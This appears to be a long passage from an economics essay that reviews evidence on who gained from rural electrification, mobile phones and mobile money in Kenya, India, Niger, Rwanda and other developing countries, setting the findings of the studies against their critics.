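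Willingness to pay is an imperfect measure of gains, especially among people with little cash. In a survey before the trial, 58% of households said they would pay $171 for a connection, but only 27% would do so if they had to find the money in six weeks. Hypothetical offers of credit raised the average stated value to $744, about the same as the cost per household at full coverage. Lee and colleagues distrust those answers, because people gave much the same reply whether the loan was large or small. A reliable supply would also have been worth more than the one households got. Families waited 188 days on average for power, and 19% of the transformers had at least one long blackout, typically lasting several months.

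The free connections are a better test because neither price nor credit kept anyone out. Lee and colleagues surveyed households about 16 and 32 months after connection and found no detectable change in consumption, assets, health or children's test scores. A combined index of economic outcomes rose by 0.02 standard deviations, give or take about 0.12. People worked somewhat longer hours and said they were more satisfied with life. Newly connected homes used about 11 kilowatt-hours a month, enough to run a one-kilowatt hotplate for about 20 minutes a day. They spent about $2 a month on electricity and saved about $1 on kerosene.

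This low consumption may explain part of the contrast with South Africa, where many newly connected families cooked with electricity. A connection is more useful to a family with appliances, and most of the Kenyan families couldn't afford them. They used electricity mainly for small things, and many already had a phone and a radio.

### India's 300-person rule

India's 2005 national electrification programme set out to wire or upgrade more than 400,000 villages. In the first phase, a village qualified only if it had a neighbourhood of more than 300 people. Burlig and Preonas compared over 10,000 villages close to that line. Those just above it were 4 percentage points more likely to have electricity for shops and businesses, and satellite images show that they became brighter at night. But three to five years later, their residents were spending no more than people in villages just below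 the line. The data rule out an average gain in spending above 2%.

That result partly reflects how little the programme changed, since nine in ten of these villages already had some household power. Burlig and Preonas scaled the result up to estimate the effect of full electrification, much as Dinkelman did with slope, which raises the upper limit on the gain to about 26%. Even a gain that large would not transform village life, but half as much would matter a great deal to a poor family.

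For larger places, the study compared districts that joined the programme early with those that joined late. Where the median village had 1,043 people, the results rule out a rise in spending of more than 30%. Where it had 2,076, the central estimate was that full electrification nearly doubles spending, but the plausible range ran from a 40% fall to more than a tripling. More convincingly, spending in the larger villages rose by 9% in districts where the programme reached most villages.

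Burlig and Preonas also compared the value of the electricity households used with the cost of construction. They assumed a fixed cost of 1.8 million rupees per village, or 6,000 rupees a person in a village of 300 and 900 in a village of 2,000. The estimated annual return was 0% for a village of 300, 13% for 1,000 and 33% for 2,000, against a usual benchmark of 10–12%. These returns are probably too high because they account for up-front costs but not for the subsidy that keeps India's rural tariffs low.

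### Firms old and new

Electricity does little for a household with one light bulb but can do a great deal for a mill or workshop. Burlig and Preonas found that the programme led to 10% more firms and 9% more jobs in firms in villages of more than 3,000 people, but found no such growth in smaller villages. The typical village firm has one or two workers, so the owners of the new firms were probably local people of modest means.

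Studies of whole regions find bigger effects on industry. Juan Pablo Rud's *Electricity Provision and Industrial Development* (2012) compared Indian states between 1965 and 1984. The Green Revolution had made irrigation more valuable, and states with plentiful groundwater extended their grids further because farmers wanted electric pumps. Using groundwater as an instrument, Rud estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in electrification went with about 14% more manufacturing output. Groundwater also gave those states bigger harvests, which could have helped their factories by raising farm incomes, but Rud ran several tests and concluded that this did not drive the result.

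Dana Kassem's *Does Electrification Cause Industrial Development?* (2024) examines which firms gained in Indonesia, using a census of manufacturers and a hypothetical grid somewhat like the Brazilian one. As the real grid spread, more firms entered and more closed, the total number of firms rose, and average productivity increased. Electricity probably made it cheaper to start a factory, and the new firms drove out the weakest incumbents, while productive incumbents could compete. Because Kassem's method resembles the one that failed in Brazil, her results need the same kind of repeated checking.

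Who gains depends largely on the type of connection. South Africa's programme gave each household enough power for a couple of lights, a small television and a small refrigerator, which is too little for even a mid-sized workshop. Dinkelman found no sign that the programme brought industry to the countryside.

### Who paid

In all three rural programmes, people paid only part of the cost of their connections, and many paid nothing. Eskom paid for South Africa's connections itself, and total spending on household electrification there was about $1.4 billion between 1993 and 2003. According to a Cape Town electrical engineer whom Dinkelman interviewed, Eskom wanted to show the government that it could reach everyone without competitors. If so, part of its return was continued protection of its monopoly, which village surveys would not record.

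By 2011, India's national government had provided about $5.45 billion and connected 17.5 million households, at roughly $310 each including village lines. Poor households paid nothing for the connection, and every user benefited from cheap tariffs. Bishop and colleagues note that electricity subsidies in developing countries are often regressive. This is because a subsidy on each unit is worth most to those who use the most electricity.

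Kenya's utility estimated that each rural connection cost it $1,435 and wanted to charge $796, twice the existing price. When the government refused, the utility said it would stop making most rural connections, and the government agreed to cover the difference for a time. In 2015 the government raised $364 million, mainly from the African Development Bank and the World Bank, to lower the price to $171.

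Some of the public money went to contractors. Lee and colleagues had the poles in their trial communities counted and found 21% fewer than the designs specified, although the invoices came to slightly more than the budget. This does not prove fraud, because engineers may have allowed for spare poles. But in a smaller set of detailed invoices, travel costs were also about a third higher than the distances justified. These contractors are the only domestic incumbents in the Kenyan evidence with a visible gain.

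### Does village size explain the disagreement?

Burlig and Preonas propose that the studies' results differ because electricity brings economic gains only in large places. Others add that the full effects take decades to appear. Ordering the studies by population tests the first explanation.

| Study | Typical population | Time covered | Estimated effect of electrification |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Burlig and Preonas | 300 | 3–5 years | Spending up by at most 26% |
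| Kenya, Lee and colleagues | 535 | Up to 32 months | No detectable change in living standards |
| India, Burlig and Preonas | 1,043 | 3–5 years | Spending up by at most 30% |
| South Africa, Dinkelman | About 1,150 | Up to 5 years | Women's employment up 9 points; disputed |
| India, Burlig and Preonas | 2,076 | 3–5 years | Spending nearly doubled; range includes zero |
| Brazil, Lipscomb and colleagues | Whole counties | 40 years | Large gains; not robust |

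India and Kenya fit the pattern, but South Africa and the Philippines do not. Dinkelman's South African communities were about the size of the Indian villages where Burlig and Preonas can rule out a gain above 30%, yet her estimates imply that full electrification would double men's earnings. In the Philippines, Chakravorty, Emerick and Ravago found that villages of around 1,200 people increased their spending enough to repay the cost of grid expansion within a year. Either something besides size, such as higher incomes or better supply, made electricity more valuable in those two countries, or the estimates are too high. For South Africa, the weaknesses of the slope method make an overestimate at least as likely. Natural experiments can also pick out places that gain more than average.

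Size probably matters partly because larger villages tend to have more customers, roads and existing businesses. The effect of fixed costs is more certain. Spreading the cost of a line over seven times as many people cuts the cost per person by six-sevenths wherever the village is, so a small village needs a much larger benefit per person to justify the expense. This makes future programmes harder to justify because, as the University of Maryland's *Getting on Electric Grid Might Not End Poverty* notes, most people without commercial electricity live in very small villages.

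The claim about decades is harder to test, since nobody followed the Kenyan households for more than three years or the Indian villages for more than about five. Brazil was the main long-run evidence for households, and Rud's two decades of data concern factories. Lee and colleagues calculated that if electricity use in the Kenyan homes grew by 10% every year, a connection would be worth at most $658, still less than its cost. When they also assumed reliable power, prompt connections and no padding of construction costs, the benefits exceeded the costs by $166 a household. A separate method, which assumed rising incomes and easier credit along with the same service improvements, gave a smaller surplus of $83. Delayed gains are therefore possible, but they depend on improvements that a power line does not bring by itself.

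### How the gains and costs fell

Electrifying small, remote villages probably cost more than it was worth, so it makes little sense to speak of shares of the gain. In Kenya, households valued a free connection at about $147, but each one cost the public at least $739. Users received all of the benefit, while taxpayers and donors bore the loss. The evidence for the first few years is fairly strong, since it comes from a randomised trial in Kenya and a very large comparison in India.

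Consumers gained light, fans and some savings on kerosene. In larger villages these gains were probably enough to justify the expense, though the estimates behind this are less precise. A household connection added little or nothing to smallholders' farm income. Electric pumps probably did raise it in places with groundwater, but these studies did not measure that effect. Some evidence suggests that women found more work, but the best-known study of this has serious problems.

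Foreign suppliers may have profited from selling cable, transformers and meters, but none of these studies measured those profits. The utilities were national, so no foreign owner collected monopoly profits from the networks. Among domestic incumbents, contractors did well and Eskom may have secured its monopoly, but Kenya's utility lost money on each connection that the state did not subsidise. New manufacturers and the more productive existing ones gained at the expense of the weakest, but the evidence comes mainly from one country.

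## Who gained from mobile phones and the internet?

Many of the Kenyan families who found little use for a power line already owned a mobile phone. Phones spread quickly through poor countries, mostly through private companies. In Niger, one of the world's poorest countries, mobile service began in 2001, and within seven years operators covered nine in ten of the farm markets that researchers tracked.

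Economists have mostly studied how phones affect markets, because a call is a cheap way to find out a price. They have also tried to measure how much phones are worth to their owners and whether fast internet creates jobs. Mobile payments are a separate business that developed later on the same networks.

### How a phone call moves goods

Suppose two villages hold markets on the same morning. Farmers bring 100 bags of cowpeas to one and 300 to the other. Twenty traders each have 3,000 shillings to spend and time to visit one market. They don't know which village had the better harvest, so ten go to each. The traders in the first village spend 30,000 shillings on 100 bags, so the price is 300 shillings a bag. Those in the second spend the same amount on 300 bags, at 100 shillings each.

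If every trader can phone ahead, traders switch to the cheaper village until the two prices match, when five go to the first village and 15 to the second.

| | Village with 100 bags | Village with 300 bags | Average price per bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No phones | 10 traders, 300 shillings | 10 traders, 100 shillings | 150 |
| All traders have phones | 5 traders, 150 shillings | 15 traders, 150 shillings | 150 |

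The price gap is gone, but farmers as a group still receive 60,000 shillings for 400 bags. Those with the large harvest gain 50 shillings a bag, while those with the small harvest lose 150 shillings a bag. A farmer who is sometimes in each group gets a steadier price over the years but no more money. The example simplifies a model that Aker and Fafchamps, in *Mobile Phone Coverage and Producer Markets*, built to explain this pattern.

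The first traders to own phones do better than the rest. A trader without a phone gets 10 or 30 bags for the same cash, depending on luck, while a trader with one can always go to the village with the glut. If he makes a fixed profit on each bag, he earns nearly 50% more than his rivals, until they buy phones too and everyone is back to 20 bags.

Farmers receive more on average only if something else changes, for example if traders pass on what they save in travel or farmers find buyers for produce that used to rot. Information should help fish sellers most, because fish spoil within hours.

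### Sardines in Kerala

On a January morning in 1997, eleven fishermen landed at Badagara, a beach in the Indian state of Kerala, found no buyers and dumped their sardines in the sea. At two beaches within 15 kilometres, 27 buyers were about to leave without enough fish, and the price was nearly 10 rupees a kilo. Jensen (2007), in *The Digital Provide*, calculated that an average boat at Badagara could have made about 3,400 rupees more, after paying for fuel, by landing at one of those beaches. But its crew had no way of knowing that at sea.

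Between 1997 and 2001, phone companies put up masts along the coast, with a signal that reached 20 to 25 kilometres offshore. They covered three stretches of coast at different times, which gave Jensen a natural experiment. He surveyed 300 boats every week for almost five years. Before phones, the price gap between two beaches in the same region was larger than the cost of the trip in 54% to 60% of cases, compared with only 3% to 8% afterwards. When only the first region had phones, the second region's figure was still 55%, and it fell to 6% once the second had them too. That timing makes it hard to attribute the change to anything else. Boats had been throwing away 5% to 8% of their catch before phones, and they threw away none afterwards.

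Fishermen's profits rose by 133 rupees a day, or 8% or 9%, even though the price of their fish fell by about 5%, partly because more fish reached buyers. They sold 23 kilos more a day. Revenue rose by 205 rupees a day, while fuel and phone costs rose by 72. Boats with phones gained 184 rupees a day and boats without them 97. The boats with phones were larger on average, which explains part of the difference. Boats without phones gained because fish no longer went unsold at their local beach when the catch there was good.

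Shoppers in inland towns paid 0.39 rupees a kilo less, a fall of just under 4%, although the estimate is imprecise and the true change could be zero. The beach price fell by 0.44 rupees, so the wholesalers and retailers in between seem to have kept about the same margin as before. A boat with a phone paid the phone company about 500 rupees a month, or 21 rupees for each day of fishing, which is only about a ninth of its extra profit.

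Jensen's paper became the standard evidence that phones help the poor. For *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists*, Srinivasan and Burrell (2015) conducted 80 interviews on the same coast in 2012. They accept that phones made the market more efficient but argue that north Kerala was unusually well prepared for them. Fishers there had once depended on middlemen who lent them money and then took the catch at whatever price the lender chose. From the 1980s, fishers' cooperatives offered their own loans and hired auctioneers to sell on the fishers' behalf. Migrants returning from the Middle East also had money to invest. By the time mobile phones arrived, many crews could already sell wherever they liked.

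The interviews also showed that owners of large boats were better placed than owners of small ones to use phones to compare prices. Owners of the largest boats, which carry crews of 45 to 50 and cost more than $100,000, choose investors at several landing places, so they have an auctioneer to call at each one. A boat with a crew of four or five usually has a single investor. It also brings in less fish, so it needs a much bigger price difference to justify a trip to another beach, and its crew would rather go home and sleep. One owner of a small boat had sold elsewhere only five or six times in the previous year, each time because he had been fishing nearby. Srinivasan and Burrell conclude that price information mattered most to the better-off fishers, investors and buyers.

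Jensen reported that debt did not tie any fisherman to a particular buyer. Srinivasan and Burrell found such ties, along with buyers who colluded to hold prices down. Their fieldwork came eleven years after his ended, so both accounts could be right for their own time.

### Grain in Niger

Niger's farmers grow millet, sorghum and cowpeas, mostly to eat, and sell some of their harvest at weekly markets that are 7.5 kilometres away on average. A two-minute call to a market ten kilometres away cost 50 cents in 2008, half the price of travelling there and back. The government already ran a price service, but farmers and traders ignored it because it gave only consumer prices, sometimes six days late.

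In *Information from markets near and far*, Aker (2010) found that phones reduced differences in consumer grain prices between markets by 10% to 16%, and by more where transport was expensive. Aker and Fafchamps then studied the prices farmers received between 1999 and 2008. Mobile coverage reduced the differences between markets by 6% for cowpeas, which insects soon ruin in storage, but had no effect on those for millet and sorghum. Farmers can store those grains until prices improve, which already evens out the price.

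Aker and Fafchamps found no effect on the average price that farmers received for any of the three crops. For cowpeas, the estimate is zero and the data rule out a rise of more than about 5%. The price farmers received for cowpeas did vary 6% less within a year, which is a modest benefit to families that have to sell soon after the harvest.

In 2006, about 30% of grain traders owned a mobile phone and used it for business, compared with less than 5% of farm households. Because so few farmers had phones, the two economists added a survey from 2009, when all 100 villages in their sample had coverage and 30% of the farmers owned phones. Phone owners were somewhat more likely to follow prices than their neighbours without phones, but they sold in about as many markets and at about the same prices. This comparison is weaker than the rest of the study, but its most likely bias would make phones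 look more useful than they are.

Finding out a price became 35% to 50% cheaper, but the gap between what farmers received in surplus areas and what consumers paid elsewhere did not change measurably. If traders spent less but their margin stayed the same, they kept the saving. They also began checking more markets and talking to more contacts as coverage spread. But nobody measured their profits over the whole period, and the saving may have been too small to show up in prices. Consumers may have gained a little. In data up to 2007, millet was 1.3% to 2.8% cheaper in areas that buy it from elsewhere, but there is no clear change in the full data.

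### A price is of little use without another buyer

A trader pays a farmer as little as she will accept, which depends on her alternatives. Suppose maize sells for 100 shillings in town and a trader pays 15 to carry it there. If the farmer's only alternative is to eat the grain, which is worth 60 to her, a lone trader can buy it for slightly more than 60. A text message telling her the town price doesn't change this, because she still has nowhere else to sell. If she can hire a cart for 25, the message helps her, because she can refuse any offer below the 75 she would keep by selling in town. If a second trader comes to the village, competition between the traders can raise the price towards 85, whether or not she knows the town price.

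In the Indian state of Maharashtra, Fafchamps and Minten (2012), in *Impact of SMS-Based Agricultural Information on Indian Farmers*, ran a randomised trial of a commercial service that sent market prices and weather reports to farmers' phones. The trial covered 933 farmers in 100 villages, according to J-PAL's *Improving Price Negotiations and Profits through SMS-based Agricultural Information for Farmers*. The farmers said they used the information, and they made small changes in where they sold and how they graded their crops, but on average they received no more for their produce.

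Vota (2026), in *AgriTech That Raises Farmer Incomes?*, describes a similar result from West Bengal. Sandip Mitra and colleagues told potato farmers in randomly chosen villages the wholesale price, but the average price the farmers received did not change. They could sell only to village middlemen, who competed only with other middlemen. Vota, who blogs about technology and development, dismissed the Kerala findings as a lie in 2016. He now thinks Jensen and his critics agree on the essential point that a phone helped a fisherman only where he could sell to another buyer. In south Kerala, where credit tied fishers to particular buyers, they generally did not gain.

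Soybean farmers in the central Indian state of Madhya Pradesh gained a new buyer from 2000, when ITC, a large Indian company, began opening warehouses where they could sell to it directly. ITC also opened internet kiosks in villages to display wholesale prices. Goyal (2010), in *Information, Direct Access to Farmers, and Rural Market Performance in Central India*, found that soybean prices in the government-regulated wholesale markets rose by 1% to 3% after the kiosks arrived. Farmers who never sold to ITC also gained, because traders in those markets now had to compete with the company for the crop.

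Karnataka, in southern India, let outside traders bid online in every state market. According to Vota, Retsef Levi and colleagues found that this raised the price of paddy (unmilled rice) by 5%, which they calculated would raise farmers' profits by 36% to 159%. Both figures can be right only if farmers had been making a profit of about 3 to 14 rupees on every 100 rupees of sales. One of the study's co-authors worked for the platform's operator. Prices for cotton, green gram and pigeon peas did not change, which the researchers link partly to the few traders who controlled those crops both before and after bidding moved online.

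| Place and product | What changed | New buyers for the seller? | What sellers received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerala, sardines | Phones at sea | Yes, on other beaches | 5% less per kilo sold, but 8–9% more profit |
| Niger, cowpeas | Phone coverage, used mainly by traders | No | No detectable change in average price |
| Maharashtra, various crops | Prices and weather by text message | No | No detectable change |
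| West Bengal, potatoes | Wholesale prices | No | No change |
| Madhya Pradesh, soybeans | Kiosks and a company buying directly | Yes | 1–3% higher price |
| Karnataka, paddy | Online bidding by outside traders | Yes | 5% higher price |
| Karnataka, cotton and two pulses | Online bidding by outside traders | Few in practice | No change |

The pattern is consistent, but it rests on only seven rows, and the new buyer always came with other changes. ITC's kiosks, for example, also told farmers about the quality of their crop, which could have raised prices by itself. The evidence from the trials without a new buyer is stronger, because researchers assigned the information at random. Where there was a new buyer, the gains were small as a share of the price, and they matter to farmers mainly because margins are so thin.

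Phone messages can help farmers in ways unrelated to bargaining, such as telling them when to plant. Vota cites a 2025 review by Robert Beach and colleagues, who estimated that digital information raised farm incomes by 6% on average, with a plausible range of 2% to 9%. Half of the ten income studies they used found no significant change.

### What a phone is worth to its owner

People buy phones for more than selling crops. The fishers whom Srinivasan and Burrell interviewed talked less about income than about staying in touch with trading partners, coordinating work and getting help in an emergency. Studies of prices measure none of these benefits, but two other methods capture more of them.

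*The Economic Impact of Mobile Phone Ownership* (Roessler and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial among low-income women in Tanzania. Some received a basic phone, some a smartphone and some cash, and the rest served as a control group. Smartphones raised household consumption substantially, but the evidence for a gain from basic phones was weaker. The trial shows that a free handset can make a poor household better off. It cannot show how the gain is divided in the market, where handset makers and networks also take a share.

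Björkegren (2019), in *The Adoption of Network Goods*, used four and a half years of call records covering nearly every mobile subscriber in Rwanda to estimate what Rwandans gained from phones they had paid for. Callers paid for each call, so the extra calls they made when prices fell or coverage improved show how much they valued talking to each contact. The value of owning a phone is the total value of the owner's calls, and it grows as more of her friends and relatives join the network. A subscriber therefore benefits her contacts, and neither she nor the operator takes that benefit fully into account.

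Because of this, a profit-seeking operator can build too little in the countryside. Rwanda's regulator required the main operator to serve rural areas, and Björkegren estimates that the rule lowered the company's profit but raised the total gain to society. Some of that gain went to city dwellers, who could now call their home villages.

In *Competition in Network Industries* (2022), Björkegren simulated what would have happened if Rwanda's government had let a strong competitor in earlier. Prices would have fallen, companies would have had more reason to build rural masts, and the benefit would have been worth about 1% of GDP. By this estimate, competition would have improved the service as well as lowering the price, whereas in the earlier example of a village with 100 households it only lowered the price.

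The result comes from a model of how customers and companies would have behaved, so it depends on assumptions that nobody can check directly. It is still some of the best evidence on how users and a supplier divided the gains from phones, because it uses the choices of almost all the customers. It also shows that political decisions partly determined this division. The main operator was the local arm of MTN, a South African group, so a licensing decision in Rwanda affected how much Rwandans paid to shareholders abroad.

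### Fast internet and jobs

Around 2010, companies landed several undersea cables on Africa's coasts, and internet speeds rose sharply in places already connected to the land cable network. Hjort and Poulsen (2019), in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, compared people living very close to the land cables with people a little further away, before and after the undersea cables arrived. Using data from 12 countries, they found large increases in employment in the connected places and little sign that the jobs had moved from elsewhere. Most of the new jobs were in skilled occupations. Workers with less schooling also gained, but less. In the countries with suitable data, more firms opened, and existing firms became more productive and exported more.

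Roodman (2024), in a published comment on the paper, found that most of these results do not hold under reasonable changes to the method. The original study counted people as connected only if they lived within a few hundred metres of a cable. Nearly all the surveys record locations less precisely than that, so many people could have been put in the wrong group. When Roodman located the survey sites differently, the gains in employment largely disappeared. The evidence from night-time lights is also doubtful, because the satellites that measured them changed at the end of 2009, just as the cables were arriving. Undersea cables may still have created jobs, but this study is now only weak evidence for a base rate.

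The best evidence on mobile internet comes from Nigeria. *The Welfare Effects of Mobile Broadband Internet*, by Bahia and colleagues, combines three rounds of a national household survey with operators' records of where they introduced 3G and 4G between 2010 and 2016. After coverage arrived, households' consumption rose and fewer households were below the poverty line. The gains were concentrated in rural areas and grew over time, but at a slowing rate. The main cause seems to have been that more people, especially women, took paid work.

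Operators tend to start with places where they expect business to grow, and comparing households before and after coverage cannot fully remove that bias. Some of the researchers also worked for the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, which has an interest in the result. Even so, they followed the same households over several years, and their finding is at least consistent with the Tanzanian trial, in which smartphones did more than basic phones.

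In the cable study, skilled workers got most of the new jobs, while in the Nigerian study, rural households and women gained. Both could be true, since fixed connections mainly serve offices and phone signals reach farms. But the cable results are in doubt, so nobody can say with confidence which kind of worker gained more.

### How the gains from phones divided

Consumers who used phones almost certainly kept a large part of the value, since they kept buying airtime with their own money and valued many calls at more than the price. The exact share is known only from models of one country. Buyers of food gained much less. Fish in Kerala and grain in Niger became at most slightly cheaper, and neither estimate is precise.

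Smallholders gained little as sellers from price information alone. This is among the better-supported findings, based on randomised trials in two Indian states and the Niger data. There is moderate evidence that they earned a few per cent more on each sale where the technology came with a new buyer. Rural households in Nigeria also gained from mobile internet through paid work, but only one study shows this.

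Traders with phones probably did well early on, and larger fishing boats gained about twice as much as boats without phones. Among incumbents, the losers were traders who had depended on being a farmer's only buyer and then faced new competitors. The evidence on traders is mostly indirect, because researchers collected data on prices much more often than on profits.

Network operators, many of them owned by foreign groups, gained wherever they faced few rivals. Their share of the total gain depended on when governments let competitors in and what governments required in return, so Rwanda's experience is a poor guide to operators' share in a country with several strong networks.

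## Who gained from mobile money?

Safaricom, Kenya's largest phone operator, now earns nearly as much from mobile money as from calls, messages and mobile data. Kenya is a useful case because there is some evidence on the gains to both households and the operator. Economists followed households there for six years after mobile money began to spread, and Safaricom publishes its accounts.

Kenyans were already sending money by phone before M-Pesa, according to Suri and Jack (2016) in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*. Someone in Nairobi bought airtime and sent it to a relative upcountry, who sold it to a neighbour, often at a discount. In March 2007 Safaricom launched its mobile money service, M-Pesa, and recipients no longer had to find a buyer for airtime. According to Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere, in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local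 development?*, M-Pesa grew out of a £1 million British aid grant to Vodafone, a British phone company. Its designers expected it to deliver small loans, but customers mostly wanted to send money.

A customer gives cash to an agent, usually a shop or petrol station, and the agent credits her phone with the same amount. She sends some of it by text message, and the recipient exchanges it for cash at an agent near him. Agents earn a commission, and Safaricom keeps the deposits in trust at commercial banks. An agent needs both cash and electronic money and often runs short of one, so a second or third agent nearby makes the service more dependable.

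Because M-Pesa paid no interest and made no loans, Kenya's central bank did not regulate it as a bank. Opening an M-Pesa account took minutes, while opening a bank account could take weeks. The banks lobbied the central bank to restrict M-Pesa but failed. From 2010 banks could use their own agents, and in 2012 one bank and Safaricom launched M-Shwari, a savings and loan account that runs through M-Pesa. By 2014 Kenya had 110,000 mobile money agents, compared with about 2,700 cash machines.

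### What M-Pesa did for households

The best-established benefit is a kind of insurance against shocks such as a lost job or a failed harvest. In earlier work, Suri and Jack found that these shocks reduced spending per person by about 7% in households without access to M-Pesa, but did not reduce it in households with access. After a shock, households with access received more money than those without, from more people and from further away.

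It is harder to establish whether M-Pesa made people richer over the long run. People who choose to use it probably differ from those who don't, so Suri and Jack compared households by their access to agents, whether or not they used the service. They measured access by the increase in the number of agents within one kilometre of each home between 2008 and 2010. In those years Safaricom could barely keep up with applications from would-be agents, and outside Nairobi it knew little about where the applicants were, so it could hardly steer them towards promising neighbourhoods. Suri and Jack ignored later growth because Safaricom and its rivals may have placed agents more strategically after 2010.

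They started in 2008 with 3,000 households in 118 areas and returned four times, the last in 2014. By then they had dropped Nairobi, where people move often, and had lost track of 35% of households elsewhere. Their main results use 1,593 households. They compared households only with others in the same area, so differences in rainfall or roads between districts cannot explain the results.

Over half of the households had no more agents nearby in 2010 than in 2008, while a quarter had at least six more. The table gives Suri and Jack's estimates of the effect of six extra agents by 2014.

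| Effect of six more agents nearby | All households | Headed by men | Headed by women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending per person in 2014 | About 7% higher | About 5% higher | 18.5% higher |
| Growth in spending, 2008–2014 | No clear change | About 3 points lower, borderline | 8.5 points higher |
| Share in extreme poverty in 2014 | About 4 points lower | About 4 points lower | 9 points lower |

On average, families with more M-Pesa agents nearby were spending more in 2014, but their spending had not grown any faster since 2008. They may have been slightly better off to begin with, or M-Pesa may already have helped them by the first survey, more than a year after its launch. Only households headed by women, a little under a quarter of the sample, gained on all three measures. Many of them were poor and becoming poorer, and M-Pesa seems mainly to have limited the decline.

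The paper is famous for its estimate that M-Pesa lifted 194,000 households out of extreme poverty, defined as living on less than $1.25 a person a day. Suri and Jack calculated this number rather than counting households. They estimated that each extra agent reduced extreme poverty by 0.7 percentage points, then multiplied this by the average increase of 4.7 agents to get about 3.3 points. They applied that reduction to Kenya's households, leaving out Nairobi, the far north and 17% of the rest, which assumes M-Pesa had no effect on the households left out. That leaves roughly 5.9 million households, and 3.3% of them is about 194,000.

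Those exclusions make the total cautious in one respect, but the statistical uncertainty in the 0.7-point estimate alone gives a range of roughly 85,000 to 300,000. The calculation also uses poverty in 2014 rather than growth in spending since 2008, which showed no average gain. The economists used the same method to estimate that 185,000 women had moved into business or retail. The evidence for that is weaker, because the shift into business is no longer statistically significant once they adjust for testing several outcomes, though the shift out of farming still is.

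### Six objections

Bateman and colleagues contest nearly all of this. Their first objection is that Suri and Jack's paper does not discuss business failure, even though almost 46% of small Kenyan firms close within a year of opening. But Suri and Jack measured household spending rather than counting each new business as a success. Their average includes every household they could find, so failed businesses already lower it. The only failures it misses are those of traders who then moved away, but there could be a fair number of them, since 35% of households were missing.

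The second objection is that new traders take customers from existing ones. This is a real gap in the evidence, because Suri and Jack did not estimate how much trade moved in this way. Suppose a woman near a new agent opens a stall and earns 100 shillings a day, 60 of them from customers who used to buy from a trader across the valley, where no agents have opened. A comparison of the two households would show a difference of 160 shillings a day, because one gained 100 and the other lost 60, but their combined gain is only 40. Bateman and colleagues think the net gain may be near zero, but they have no measurement of it either, and they leave out the shoppers, who may benefit from another stall.

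Their third complaint, that the paper ignores debt, has been strengthened by later events. M-Pesa made borrowing as easy as sending money. *How to Make Mobile Money and Digital Financial Services Work for Consumers*, by Sommer, Nsengumuremyi and colleagues, cites a 2021 survey in which 46% of people who borrowed through a phone app had defaulted, compared with 22% of bank borrowers. By the end of 2024, nearly 14 million Kenyans had a recorded default on a digital loan. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Kenya National Financial Inclusion Strategy (2025-2028)* (2025) reports that the share of adults in good financial health, meaning those able to manage daily expenses, cope with shocks and invest in the future, fell from 39.6% in 2016 to 18.3% in 2024.

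Those figures make it risky to assume that the gains from a money-transfer service also apply to today's M-Pesa, whose overdraft facility had 17.7 million customers in the year to March 2026. They don't overturn the 2014 results, since much of the lending came later. They also don't prove that phone loans caused the decline, because the same years include the pandemic.

Bateman and colleagues also object that much of M-Pesa's profit goes to foreign shareholders. This is true and affects how the gains are divided, but it doesn't reduce the gain that Suri and Jack measured, because households bought food and other goods with what they had left after paying M-Pesa's fees.

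The fifth objection is that M-Pesa only helps people who have better-off relatives. Suri and Jack accept that some of the extra spending could be money transferred from other households, whose losses would offset part of the gain. A transfer can still create value, because 1,000 shillings matter more to a family that has just lost its harvest than to a cousin with a salary. But the critics are right that a family whose relatives are all poor gains little from being able to ask them for help faster.

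Finally, critics are wrong to say that the study has no control group and followed only participants who had selected themselves. Its comparison group is households that gained few or no agents, and it included people who never used M-Pesa. A better criticism is that agents may have preferred richer places. In tests reported in the original paper's supplement, household wealth, phone ownership and occupation in 2008 did not predict where agents would multiply, and neither did food consumption in a rural survey from just before M-Pesa spread. Households with bank accounts did get about 0.4 more new agents on average. That bias is small next to the average increase of 4.7, but it would make M-Pesa look better than it was.

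Bateman and colleagues add that FSD Kenya and the Gates Foundation, which both promote mobile finance, funded the research. That is a good reason to check the results against evidence from elsewhere, though it doesn't prove anything about them.

### Three trials outside Kenya

*Remitting Against Poverty*, by Lee, Mahmud and colleagues, reports an experiment in Bangladesh with 815 pairs, each made up of a family in the poor northwest and a relative who had moved to the capital, Dhaka. A randomly chosen half of the pairs received a 30- to 45-minute lesson on bKash, a mobile money service, with practice transfers. A year later, bKash use among the rural families in this group was 48.5 percentage points higher than in the control group, and these families were consuming more and were less poor.

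After eight years that difference had disappeared, because the control group had learned without a lesson and about 70% of both groups were using mobile money. Families who had the lesson still owned productive assets, mainly land, worth 33% more, a difference of $2,794 after adjusting for local prices. The team calculates that the benefits were 85 times the cost of the lesson. That ratio is uncertain because the evidence for a rise in total assets is only borderline. It also measures the value of starting a few years early, so it is little help in estimating the value of mobile money to people who would otherwise never have had it.

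The relatives in Dhaka did not share in the gain. Their own spending did not change detectably in either survey, and there was weak and unreliable evidence that their health suffered in the first year. This fits the critics' point that some of the rural benefit was a transfer from workers in the city.

*Is mobile money changing rural Africa?* (Batista and Vicente, 2025) describes an experiment that brought mobile money to randomly chosen villages in Mozambique that had never had it. Rural households received more remittances and became better off, especially after floods and other misfortunes. More people moved away, and farming activity and investment in the villages fell. A smallholder family could gain from mobile money while farming less, much as the women in Suri and Jack's study left farming.

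A trial in northern Uganda found much smaller gains, according to the researchers' own account, VoxDev's *The impact of mobile money on poor rural households* (2023). A firm working for the operator Airtel tried to recruit mobile money agents in randomly chosen areas, some of the poorest and most remote in the country. The average household did not use mobile money more, save more or receive more transfers. Families who already received remittances may have saved on travel and eaten better, but those effects were not statistically reliable. When the researchers asked people why they didn't use the service, 44% said they didn't have enough money.

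| Place | Situation at the start | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 69% of households had a phone; 40% received remittances | Agents nearby | Households headed by women gained; no clear growth on average |
| Bangladesh | Every family had a relative in Dhaka | A lesson and practice | Early gain in consumption faded; assets stayed higher |
| Mozambique | No agents in the villages | Agents, village theatre, payments for opening accounts | Welfare and migration up, farming down |
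| Northern Uganda | 28% had a phone; 15% received remittances | Agents only | No reliable effect on the average household |

The simplest explanation is that mobile money makes existing transfers cheaper and safer, so it helps families that have a phone and someone to send them money. In northern Uganda, few families had either. But few transfers can't be the whole explanation, because the average household in the Ugandan trial received about 0.6 a year, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 in rural Mozambique. The Mozambican villages also got demonstrations and payments for signing up. Even one transfer in two years can help a household a lot if it arrives in the month of a flood.

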